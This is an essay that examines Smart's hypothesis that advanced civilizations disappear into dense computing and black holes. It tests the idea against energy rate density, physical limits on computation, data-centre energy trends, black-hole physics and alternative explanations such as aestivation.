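Chaisson proposes energy rate density, the rate of energy flow per gram, as a measure of complexity. It gives a sensible order across broad categories, rising from galaxies through stars, plants and animals to human society, but it works less well for particular cases. Near the end of its life the Sun will reach about 2,000, more than twice the value for a plant. A fighter jet scores far above any complete computer, which Chaisson accepts, remarking that computers are complex but "not amazing enough for them to fly". Since a jet is not more intelligent than a computer, energy rate density is a poor guide to which systems are the most intelligent.

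*Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023) collects other awkward cases from Chaisson's 2001 book. A common soil bacterium can reach 10 million units, about a hundred times as much as a person riding a bicycle. Solis also objects that Chaisson counts all the energy that passes through a system, including what it wastes. The less efficient of two machines that do the same job therefore looks more complex. Chaisson replies to such objections that he is looking for general trends and that a sample this varied will always have outliers. That is a reasonable defence of a rough guide to cosmic history, but Smart needs more than that because he extrapolates the trend far beyond anything that exists.

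The difficulty with waste also shows why density and efficiency can come apart. For a computer, energy rate density is the product of two other quantities:

Φₘ = (operations per second per gram) × (energy per operation)

Greater efficiency lowers the second factor, so Φₘ rises only if the first factor grows by more than the second shrinks. A phone that weighs 200 grams and draws one watt has an energy rate density of 50,000. ENIAC, the room-sized American computer of the 1940s, had 64,000. The phone is billions of times more efficient but scores slightly lower on Chaisson's measure. His five examples of complete computers, from ENIAC to a laptop of about 2010, show only a fourfold rise over sixty years. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, has the highest value.

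In AI chips, density and efficiency have recently risen together. From Nvidia's V100 (2017) to its B200 (2024), the energy for one standard 16-bit operation fell from about 2.4 to 0.44 trillionths of a joule, while the power per gram of silicon rose by about 70 percent. As a result, each gram performed about nine times as many operations per second. Operations per second per gram is probably the best measure for Smart to use, since it counts computing rather than heat. But engineers raised the power because their customers wanted speed and could pay for cooling. Phone makers made different choices because their customers want a battery that lasts all day.

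Another of Smart's arguments about efficiency, which doesn't depend on Chaisson, is that each new level of complexity processes information with weaker bonds. Atomic nuclei are held together by the strong force, molecules by chemical bonds, and cells by weaker attractions between molecules, while computers work by moving single electrons. He ends the list with black holes and gravity, the weakest force, though he puts a question mark next to gravity. Gravity is very weak between two particles, but in a black hole it overwhelms every other force, so a black hole hardly continues a trend toward weaker bonds.

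### Where the 250 to 600 years come from

Smart expects civilizations like ours to approach black-hole-like density in roughly 250 to 600 years if computing keeps accelerating. He takes these dates from physicists' calculations of the longest Moore's law could last. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles about every two years.

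The lower date depends on a limit that the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd worked out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If it turned all its mass into energy for computing, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

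A laptop in 2000 managed very roughly 10¹⁰. The limit is about 2¹³⁵ times higher, so a computer would need 135 doublings to reach it. That would take about 200 years if each doubling takes 18 months, or 270 if each takes two years. The same calculation starting from the speed of the B200's silicon, at the pace of improvement since 2017, gives about 109 doublings over some 240 years.

The arithmetic is correct but assumes that the doubling never slows. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and warned that engineers might never reach the limits he calculated. He noted that another two decades of progress at the same rate would bring computers to the scale of individual atoms. Those two decades ended in 2020, and the most advanced transistors are still about 45 nanometres apart, or about 200 atoms.

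Lloyd's laptop reaches its maximum speed while still filling a litre, so a computer could reach his limit without reaching black-hole density. Squeezing the laptop into a black hole would not let it perform any more operations per second. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors at full speed would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is roughly the output of the Sun and the energy budget of a Kardashev Type II civilization.

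The upper date comes from *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), in which Krauss and Starkman estimated how much computing any civilization could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. The two physicists imagined a civilization that sends self-copying machines in all directions at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The civilization could collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

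"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. The paper doesn't spell out the last step, but its limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take just under 600 years. This calculation starts from a single bit, so starting from the computing people already do would give a shorter time. Lloyd, in Edge's *The Computational Universe*, also says that Moore's law must end in about 600 years, because by then it would have used up all the matter and energy in the universe.

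Growth could therefore continue for at most 600 years, and no civilization could get near that limit. Its fastest machines would by then be 600 light years from home, while most of the matter in the calculation lies billions of light years away. The scenario also describes the most extreme expansion that physics permits. A civilization that stayed at home, as Smart expects, would have only a tiny fraction of that energy and would reach its limit much earlier.

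Calculations based on other limits give different dates. Schenkman (2009), writing for the news service Inside Science, reported on two physicists who calculated that processors would reach the maximum possible speed in less than a century if they kept improving at their past rate. Estimates like these show that exponential growth reaches any physical limit within a few centuries, but they can't show which limit engineers will meet first or whether the growth will continue long enough to reach any of them.

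### More efficient chips and more electricity

Chips are still getting denser, but more slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. TSMC says they fit about 15 percent more transistors in the same area than its previous generation and use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. In the best years of Moore's law, each new generation doubled the number of transistors in a given area.

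Chip designers have made up part of the difference by using more silicon. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, but about twice the area. Its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200 and needs roughly twice the power. The most powerful computing installations are also taking up more space. ENIAC filled a large room, while the site that OpenAI and its partners have been building in Abilene, Texas, consists of eight buildings designed to draw 1.2 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

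Smart's hypothesis depends on how total resource use changes. The energy a civilization uses for computing is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the energy each one takes. Efficiency can replace growth in energy use only if it improves at least as fast as the number of operations rises.

For most of the 2010s, data centres did far more computing with almost the same amount of electricity. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the work done by the world's data centres rose by about 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 percent. Anyone who looked at computing in 2018 could have seen this as good support for Smart's view.

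Demand for computing then began to grow faster than its energy efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. Their consumption had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017, and in 2025 the agency projected that it would reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Efficiency and total consumption can both rise within one company. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but its data centres used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

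Economists call this pattern the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Sandberg said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when people switched to LED bulbs, many began leaving the lights on. The effect is not universal, and homes in many rich countries use less electricity for lighting than they once did. It is strongest where people want much more of something as it gets cheaper, which has been true of computing for most of its history.

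Smart's method of extrapolation, if applied to total energy use, points to a civilization that would be easy to see, which is awkward for his hypothesis. The world's data centres now draw an average of about 47 billion watts. If that kept growing by 12 percent a year, in a little over fifty years they would need as much power as all of humanity uses today. They would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 135 years and the Sun's whole output in about 325, which is within Smart's window of 250 to 600 years. Neither extrapolation deserves much trust over such a period, but there is no obvious reason to extend the density curve and not the energy curve.

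Companies are already looking beyond Earth for power. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia AI chip into orbit, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites carrying its own AI chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and described the plan as a first step toward a Kardashev Type II civilization. Most of these satellites may never fly, and low orbit is far short of interstellar expansion. But the companies are proposing them because they want more computing than they expect to be able to power on the ground, so in this case denser computing is leading to expansion into space.

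Smart can answer that this is to be expected in the middle of a growth curve. In his view, every technology follows an S-curve, as knowledge does in Sandberg's logistic equation, and a denser technology takes over once the curve levels off. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. He applies the same pattern to society, where he sees human population growth levelling off while computers are only at the start of their curve. On this account, slower progress in silicon is a sign that something denser will soon replace it, and the rush to build data centres will end as earlier booms did.

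History supports his claim that denser computing technologies keep replacing older ones. People have predicted the end of progress in computing many times, and engineers have candidates for the next step, such as stacking circuits in many layers or computing with light. History gives less support to his claim about total use, because each denser technology spread much further than the one it replaced. The world had a few thousand computers in the age of vacuum tubes and has billions of phones today, and computing's total electricity use has grown too. The increase in density must also end at some point. A civilization that had packed its computers as densely as physics allows could get more computing only by going out and collecting more matter.

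## Black holes as computers and as a way to reach the far future

Smart expects a civilization that keeps packing its computers more densely to eventually want a black hole. Besides the role he gives black holes in the reproduction of universes, he sees five attractions in them. A black hole would be the fastest possible computer. Time passes slowly near it, so a civilization there would reach the far future quickly, and mergers between black holes would bring separate civilizations together. Black holes also bend light, so they could serve as telescopes, and matter falling toward them releases a great deal of energy. All five ideas have some basis in real physics, but most of the benefits are available only outside the horizon, and some require a black hole of a particular size.

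### Speed and memory

Lloyd's limit of 2E/πħ operations a second, for a computer with energy *E*, follows from how quickly a quantum bit can flip. Suppose that a quantum bit starts as a 0, and that this state is an equal combination of two energy levels, one at zero and one at energy ε. The two components oscillate at different rates, so they drift out of step by ε/ħ radians a second. After a time πħ/ε they are half a cycle apart, and the bit has flipped to 1. The bit's average energy is E = ε/2, so the flip takes

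t = πħ/2E

The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that no quantum system with average energy *E* can reach a fully distinguishable state any sooner, so the limit holds for every logic gate. Lloyd points out that dividing the energy among *N* gates makes each gate *N* times slower, so the total number of operations per second stays the same. A kilogram of matter contains mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the ultimate laptop can perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

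The formula doesn't include volume, so squeezing a one-kilogram computer into a black hole doesn't make it faster. It does bring the computer's parts closer together. In Lloyd's one-litre laptop, a signal takes about ten billion times longer to cross the machine than a bit takes to flip, so distant parts have to work on separate pieces of a problem. In a black hole the two times are about equal, so every bit can influence every other within a single step. This helps only with problems in which each step depends on the one before.

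The price of compression is memory. The one-litre laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, although it would have to be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees to do so. A black hole's memory is proportional to the area of its horizon:

I = 4πGM²/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram this comes to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about the capacity of 160 large hard drives. Even cold, ordinary matter could store far more. A kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and with one bit on each it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second without turning any of its mass into energy.

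A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so heavier black holes store more per kilogram. Above about 260,000 tonnes, a black hole can store more than ordinary matter of the same mass with one bit per nucleus. A black hole also stores more than anything else of the same size, but this helps only a civilization that is short of space. Smart's argument works only if space is the scarce resource, and a civilization that has most of a galaxy to itself is more likely to run short of energy.

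Lloyd's speed limit may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a stricter limit of about 10⁴⁷ operations a second for a one-kilogram black hole. Physicists also use "operation" very broadly. Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers* (2004) explains that, to a physicist, rocks and atom bombs are computers too, since they register and process information. A black hole may well perform 10⁵⁰ operations a second per kilogram of its mass, but a civilization would still have to control those operations to compute what it wanted.

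### Getting an answer out

In Einstein's theory, nothing that enters a black hole comes out, including the result of a calculation. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that quantum effects make black holes emit faint radiation and lose mass, and that smaller ones are hotter and evaporate faster. Lloyd suggests that a programmer could form a black hole from matter arranged to encode a problem, let the horizon process the information, and look for the answer in subtle correlations within the Hawking radiation.

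The method works only if the radiation carries the information out. Hawking at first believed that black holes destroy the information. Most physicists now think it escapes, and calculations since 2019 support this view. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, and there is no complete theory of how the information gets into the radiation.

Lloyd's one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about two trillionths of a proton's radius. It would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, like the fastest supercomputers of the early 2020s, would need about three million years to do as many. The black hole would have no more memory than a modest data centre.

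Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, work out which black holes a civilization would choose. They use the physicist Don Page's result that almost no information comes out of a black hole until it has lost about half its mass. The wait grows with the cube of the mass. Combining *n* equal black holes into one therefore multiplies their total memory by *n*, but makes the wait to read it n³ times as long. A civilization that wants more memory without a longer wait should instead build more small black holes.

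Dvali and Osmanov calculate that a black hole used as a computer would have a mass of 1,200 tonnes if it gave answers in about a second. Making one would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week, concentrated in a region about two millionths of a proton's radius across. They expect civilizations would do this by colliding particles at very high energies.

| Mass | Horizon radius | Memory (bits) | Approximate lifetime | Longest possible survival inside |
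|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ seconds |
| 1,200 tonnes | 2 × 10⁻²¹ m | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1 second | 9 × 10⁻³⁰ seconds |
| The Sun | 3 km | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 10⁶⁷ years | 15 microseconds |
| The Milky Way's central black hole | 13 million km | 3 × 10⁹⁰ | 10⁸⁷ years | 67 seconds |

A black hole as heavy as the Sun has an enormous memory that nobody outside could use. It is also colder than the background radiation that fills space, so for now it would absorb more energy than it emits. It could begin to evaporate only after the universe had cooled a great deal.

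Reading a black hole's output may be a bigger problem than waiting for it. In 2013 Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued that the time even a quantum computer would need to decode Hawking radiation grows, in general, exponentially with the number of bits in the black hole. If they are right, a civilization would need a better computer than the black hole to read what the black hole had computed. Careful preparation might make the answer easier to find, but nobody has shown how.

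Dvali and Osmanov's proposal also fits badly with the disappearance that Smart wants to explain. Each of their 1,200-tonne black holes would shine with about one seven-thousandth of the Sun's power for a second or so, and a busy civilization would make thousands of them. Shielding might stop most of the radiation but not the neutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so Dvali and Osmanov recommend searching for these civilizations with neutrino detectors. They also discuss other dense quantum states, called saturons, that store information in much the same way. A civilization could use saturons instead of black holes unless it needed the highest density, because a saturon as dense as a black hole of the same size would collapse into one.

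### Slow clocks outside the horizon

Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so someone could spend a short time there and return to find that centuries had passed elsewhere. How slowly depends on how the visitor stays there. A clock that hovers at a distance *r* from the centre of a non-rotating black hole runs at

√(1 − r_s/r)

times the rate of a distant clock, where r_s is the radius of the horizon. Close enough to the horizon the rate approaches zero, so in principle there is no limit to how far into the future a hovering observer could travel.

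Hovering requires an engine, or some kind of support, that pushes outward with an acceleration of

a = GM/(r²√(1 − r_s/r))

The formula for the acceleration needed to hover has the square root from the time-dilation formula in its denominator, so the acceleration becomes infinite at the horizon. At Sagittarius A*, the Milky Way's central black hole, an observer who wanted time to pass at half the normal rate would have to withstand about 400,000 times Earth's gravity. At a hundredth of the normal rate, it would be 36 million times. Electronics designed for artillery shells survive shocks of 15,000 times Earth's gravity or more, but those shocks last only a moment. The acceleration is lower at heavier black holes, but hovering comfortably at a hundredth of the normal rate would require one of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ solar masses, over a thousand times heavier than any that astronomers know.

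An orbiting visitor is in free fall and feels no such weight. On a circular orbit around a non-rotating black hole, gravity and speed together slow a clock to √(1 − 3r_s/2r) of the normal rate. Orbits closer than 3r_s are unstable, and at 3r_s a clock runs at √(1/2), or about 71%, of the normal rate. A traveller who spent a hundred years there by their own clock would return to find that only 141 years had passed.

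Rotation helps, because stable orbits extend closer to a spinning black hole if they go round in the same direction as its spin. With *x* for the orbit's radius in units of GM/c² and *s* for the spin as a fraction of its maximum, the number of outside years that pass in each of the traveller's years is

(1 + s/x^(3/2)) / √(1 − 3/x + 2s/x^(3/2))

Kip Thorne calculated in 1974 that infalling gas can spin a black hole up to only about 0.998 of the maximum, because the hole also captures some of the light from the gas, which counteracts the spin-up. At that spin the last stable orbit is at x = 1.24, and the formula gives a factor of about 11. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) cites a spin of around 0.90 for Sagittarius A*, which would allow a factor of 2.7.

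Thorne also advised the makers of the film *Interstellar*, in which an hour on one planet equals seven years on Earth. Schnittman (2019) explains in *Life on Miller's Planet* that this factor of about 60,000 requires a black hole whose spin is within one part in 10¹⁴ of the maximum. Reiss and Feng consider such a spin highly unrealistic. They prefer unstable orbits around ordinary black holes. These orbits can be as close as 1.5r_s and can slow time by any factor. A crew orbiting Sagittarius A* could slow time by a factor of about 100 before the difference in gravity between head and feet became uncomfortable.

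The ship would have to correct its course constantly, like someone balancing a pencil on its point, and push through the gas around the black hole. For a ship with a frontal area of 1,000 square metres, Reiss and Feng estimate that overcoming the drag would take between 4.5 × 10¹³ and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ watts. The lower figure is about twice humanity's present power use. The higher one is a few hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

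Another drawback of slow time is heating. To someone whose clock runs slow, incoming light has a higher frequency and arrives at a faster rate, so the heating grows with the square of the factor by which time slows. Schnittman calculates that at a factor of 2,000, the faint background radiation of space would keep a planet warm enough for liquid water, but it would come from a small patch of sky at about 30,000 degrees and include dangerous ultraviolet. Near the centre of a galaxy, starlight would provide the same warmth at a factor of only 23. *Life under a black sun* (2016) describes the hotter sky as partly an opportunity, because a civilization could draw power from it, but concludes that conditions at the factor in the film would be rather harsh.

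Travel into the future therefore remains a reason to go to a black hole, and it requires only a place near one. But it conflicts with fast computing, because a computer whose clock runs a hundred times slower completes a hundredth as many operations in each outside year. A civilization that reached the future this way would fall behind any rival that stayed in normal time. *Habitable zones around almost extremely spinning black holes (black sun revisited)* (2020) similarly notes that life on a planet with an extreme time factor would have had much less time to evolve.

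There are also easier ways to reach the future. A mind that runs on a computer could switch itself off and restart at a set time. People who wanted to stay awake could use fast ships. If a ship accelerates at about Earth's gravity for roughly ten years by its own clocks, by then 10,000 years pass outside for each year aboard. Reiss and Feng imagine a civilization of tens of thousands of such ships that meet at agreed places across the galaxy. It would get the slow time that Smart wants from a black hole, but by expanding into space.

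### What someone falling in would see

Smart writes that an astronaut who falls into a black hole would see the rest of the universe's history play out, but Grib and Pavlov (2009) show in *Is it possible to see the infinite future of the Universe* that this is wrong for a non-rotating black hole. The same claim appears in many popular books. Grib and Pavlov quote one in which the astronaut would watch the Sun swell into a red giant and shrink to a white dwarf.

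An astronaut falling into a black hole is moving away from the light that comes in from behind, so only light that left within a limited period catches up before the fall ends. A hovering astronaut would see the outside world speed up, but the idea that a falling one sees it speed up without limit comes from mistakenly reversing what a distant observer sees. Light from the falling astronaut takes longer and longer to climb away, so to a distant observer the astronaut seems to slow down and freeze just outside the horizon.

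Grib and Pavlov give a formula for the last signal that can reach a falling astronaut before the horizon. If the astronaut starts from rest at four times the horizon radius of Sagittarius A*, the fall to the horizon lasts 8.4 minutes by the astronaut's watch. The last light to reach the astronaut before the horizon left the starting point 7.7 minutes after the astronaut did, by distant clocks. The astronaut therefore sees slightly less history than if they had stayed at home. During the remaining 31 seconds of the fall, they see about 15 more seconds of it.

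Toporensky and Popov (2022), in *How to delay death and look further into the future*, calculate that an astronaut who fires a powerful engine at the horizon would see a longer stretch of outside history than one who falls freely. A stronger engine would extend it further, but no engine could make it infinite. They call the belief that a falling astronaut sees the infinite future one of the most popular misconceptions about black holes.

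Once inside a black hole's horizon, a traveller cannot use a rocket to delay death by much. *No Way Back* (Lewis and Kwan 2007) discusses the longest time anyone can survive between the horizon and the singularity, which is πGM/c³. This is about 15 microseconds for a black hole of one solar mass, and someone falling freely from far away has less than half as long. For the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, with a mass of 6.5 billion Suns, the limit is about 28 hours. Lewis and Kwan advise a traveller to fire the rocket after crossing the horizon until reaching the path that gives the longest life, and then turn it off. Toporensky and Popov show that a traveller who keeps the engine running instead will see slightly more of the outside world's future but live a slightly shorter life.

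Smart could defend his claim by pointing out that real black holes spin. The exact solution for a rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first, and *Falling into the Schwarzschild black hole. Important details* (2008) confirms that an astronaut who crossed it would have the whole future of the outside universe in view. But all that light would arrive in a single flash of unlimited energy, so even this case is a poor way to watch history. Grib and Pavlov report that the energy would probably turn the inner horizon into a singularity, and that physicists had not settled whether anything could pass through it.

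The short time inside also undermines the idea of moving a civilization's computers into a black hole. If Lloyd's limit applies there, which nobody has established, the number of operations a black hole's mass could perform before reaching the singularity is

(2Mc²/πħ) × (πGM/c³) = 2GM²/ħc

This is about one operation for every nine bits of the black hole's memory, whatever its mass. For a black hole of one solar mass, it comes to 1.7 × 10⁷⁶ operations. At Lloyd's rate for cold matter, a solar mass of ordinary computers could do that many in ten days and continue for billions of years, given enough energy. Unless something survives the singularity, as in Smolin's conjecture about new universes, a civilization that enters a black hole to compute gives up nearly all the computing it could have done.

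### Merging with other civilizations

Smart also gives a social reason for entering black holes. Civilizations that develop separately learn different things and would benefit from comparing what they know, but they are too far apart to meet easily. If each one lived in a black hole, he argues, gravity would eventually bring the black holes of neighbouring galaxies together, and the wait would seem short because time would pass more slowly for them.

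But most black holes never merge. Gravitational-wave detections suggest that two stellar-mass black holes merge about once every few hundred thousand years in a galaxy like ours. At that rate, well under one percent of the Milky Way's roughly 100 million black holes would merge in ten billion years, and most of those would be in pairs that were already orbiting each other. Over much longer periods, astronomers expect chance encounters to throw most of a galaxy's stars and black holes out of the galaxy, while only a minority fall into the central black hole.

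A civilization could try to steer a black hole. Reiss and Feng calculate that moving one of 14 solar masses 200 light years in two million years would take a peak power of about 10²⁶ watts, a large fraction of the Sun's output. A radio message would cover the same distance in 200 years using almost no energy. A smaller black hole would be easier to move, but this is also true of an ordinary computer.

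Civilizations living inside black holes would also miss the merger that was meant to bring them together. Anyone who enters a star-sized black hole reaches its singularity within microseconds, or milliseconds in a large one, by their own clock, and can receive signals only from a similarly short stretch of outside history. Two civilizations in separate black holes could exchange anything only if they went in at almost exactly the time of the merger. Civilizations that stayed in orbit outside could meet, but they would hardly need the black holes to merge.

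The merger is the weakest of Smart's five attractions, but it does have one benefit for a civilization that uses the horizon as a memory. Two black holes of equal mass can store almost twice as much after they merge as they could separately, because storage capacity grows with the square of the mass. By Dvali and Osmanov's rule, though, retrieving any information from the new black hole would take nearly eight times as long.

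### Lenses and fuel

Gravitational lensing is real and useful. Light that passes a mass *M* at a distance *b* bends by an angle of 4GM/(c²b), so rays passing on opposite sides meet b²/(2r_s) behind it, where r_s is the mass's Schwarzschild radius. For light that grazes the Sun, this is about 550 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Engineers have studied sending a telescope that far to photograph planets around other stars, since the Sun's gravity could make a distant point of visible light appear about a hundred billion times brighter.

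At a given distance, a black hole with the Sun's mass bends light no more strongly than the Sun does. But it is far smaller, so light can pass much closer to it and come to a focus much sooner. Rays that pass at 100 times the horizon radius meet less than 15,000 kilometres away, and no bright star spoils the view. The telescope could also turn to a new target easily, whereas one using the Sun would have to travel for years. This is still a reason to want a black hole, but the observer has to stay outside it, in line with it and the target, because someone beyond the horizon could not send the pictures to anyone outside.

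The case for black holes as energy sources is stronger still. Gas that spirals toward a black hole rubs against itself, heats up and shines. Astronomers observe this in X-ray binaries, where a black hole or neutron star pulls gas from a companion star. By the time gas reaches the last stable orbit of a non-rotating black hole, it has released 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. The figure is about 32 percent for a black hole at Thorne's spin limit and 42 percent for one at the theoretical maximum. Turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases 0.7 percent. A spinning black hole also stores energy in its rotation. Reiss and Feng calculate that a black hole of 14 solar masses, spinning close to the maximum rate, could supply a Kardashev Type II civilization for thousands of times the present age of the universe.

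All of this energy comes from outside the horizon. Matter that has crossed it can return energy only through the black hole's rotation or, very slowly, through Hawking radiation. A power station near a black hole would also need fuel and a lot of equipment. To match the Sun's output at 10 percent efficiency, it would consume about 40 million tonnes of matter a second, or the mass of the Earth every 4 to 5 million years.

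No single black hole provides everything on Smart's list. A black hole used as a computer would need a mass of about a thousand tonnes to give readable answers, and would last a second or so. A comfortable trip into the future requires a black hole of millions of solar masses, while one with the mass of a star is enough for a lens or a power station. A civilization that wanted all these things would need several black holes of very different masses, with its telescopes, engines and collectors in ordinary space around them. The horizons would not hide that machinery, and the waste heat would have to go somewhere, perhaps partly into the black holes.

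## Versions without black holes

Other writers have proposed ways for advanced intelligence to disappear from view without entering a black hole. It might become unrecognizable, leave for another universe, lie dormant until the universe has cooled, or move to the dim edge of the galaxy.

### Minds that nobody would recognize

The oldest of these proposals is what Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox*, calls the transcendence hypothesis. In this proposal, advanced civilizations turn into "something else" that nobody would recognize as a civilization, rather than destroying themselves or spreading through the galaxy. Ćirković traces the idea to Tsiolkovsky, who wrote about the missing aliens in 1933, long before Fermi raised the question. Tsiolkovsky concluded that much older civilizations had grown into a "superreason" with nearly godlike powers and, presumably, interests that humans could not conceive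 of. Such a mind could be in plain view, and humans would miss it only because they wouldn't recognize what they were seeing.

The usual reason for expecting such strangeness is age. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) collects estimates that the oldest civilizations are between 1.7 and 8 billion years old. Dick argues that culture changes minds much faster than biology does, so most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial by now. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World* (Gato-Rivera, 2004) reports the astronomer Robert Jastrow's blunter conclusion that beings that old would regard us as larvae and would not want to talk to us. Vinge similarly suggests that older minds are too weird for us to interact with.

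Alien civilizations' strangeness and lack of interest in us could explain why they don't talk to us, but not why astronomers see no waste heat or large structures. Astronomers could detect these without understanding what the civilizations were doing.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem found a way round this difficulty in "The New Cosmogony", a 1971 story in the form of a Nobel Prize lecture. In the story, the oldest civilizations have partly engineered what scientists call the laws of nature. The limit on the speed of light, for example, keeps civilizations from forming coalitions. Astronomers can't find anything artificial because they have nothing natural to compare it with.

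The Estonian palaeontologist Olev Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that the most advanced minds have no technology. Vinn defines civilization as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings to exist, think and explore. Humans need writing because they forget, and telescopes because their eyes are weak. A being with perfect memory, unlimited senses and direct contact with other minds would need neither. Vinn expects every successful civilization to eventually create beings close to this ideal and then abandon its technology.

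The word "unlimited" is the weak point, because any memory is made of something that will develop errors, and correcting them takes energy. A library and a telescope inside the mind would still give off heat. Vinn (2025), in *Technological Signatures of Super Civilizations*, had argued more modestly that advanced civilizations keep their technology but make it so small and efficient that it becomes practically invisible. That version is closer to Smart's and doesn't require a mind without limits.

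### Leaving for another universe

In some physical theories, our universe is a "brane", a three-dimensional surface within a space of more dimensions. Matter and light can't leave the surface, but gravity spreads through the whole space. Other branes may lie alongside ours, perhaps less than a millimetre away along an extra dimension.

According to Gato-Rivera, who cites a private communication, the string theorist Cumrun Vafa thought that the absence of aliens might be the first proof that brane worlds exist. All advanced aliens would have emigrated to better universes, because ours would be a negligible share of the whole. We would not see them because their light could not reach us from there. Smart's civilizations also leave, but their black holes remain in our universe.

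Gato-Rivera draws the opposite conclusion from the same physics. If civilizations can cross between branes, those from other universes can come here too. A parallel galaxy might be easier to reach than the far side of one's own, and empires could spread through several universes at once. Visitors could then have come from more places, which makes their absence harder to explain. Vafa's version works only if nearly all the travel is out of our universe, and nobody has given a reason why our universe should be worse than its neighbours.

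### Waiting for the universe to cool

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that advanced civilizations are asleep because the universe is currently too warm for efficient computing. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers.

The argument depends on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 into a known state, usually 0. This halves the number of states the cell could be in, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If they have a temperature *T*, they do so by absorbing heat equal to *T* times the entropy. Erasing one bit therefore costs at least

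E = kT ln 2

The limit doesn't apply to every step of a computation. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, can in principle avoid it. But such a computer still makes occasional errors, and it has to erase bits to correct them.

The coldest thing that is available everywhere is the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, at 2.725 kelvin. As space expands, this temperature falls. Once dark energy dominates the expansion, it drops by a factor of about 2.7 every 14 billion years or so. It can't fall to zero, because a universe whose expansion accelerates has a horizon, and this horizon gives off radiation as a black hole's does. Its temperature is ħH/2πk, where *H* is the final expansion rate, or about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background will reach that floor in a trillion years or a little more. Dividing today's temperature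 by the final one gives the claimed gain:

2.725 / (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

| Surroundings | Temperature (K) | Minimum energy per erased bit (J) | Erasures per joule, relative to today's sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.009 |
| Cosmic background today | 2.725 | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |
| Black hole with the Sun's mass | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Cosmic background in about 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁻³² | 3 × 10⁸ |
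| Milky Way's central black hole | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Final temperature of the universe | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ | 10³⁰ |

On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait would power about a hundred times as many erasures as converting the mass of the observable universe today.

A working computer would gain much less. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most errors come from quantum tunnelling instead of heat, so further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable. At the final temperature, a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would also have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. Sandberg and colleagues regard a machine at 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic. It could erase about 10⁹³ bits before its fuel ran out, compared with roughly 10⁸⁵ if it used the same fuel at today's background temperature.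 This gain, a factor of about 300 million, is still a good reason to wait.

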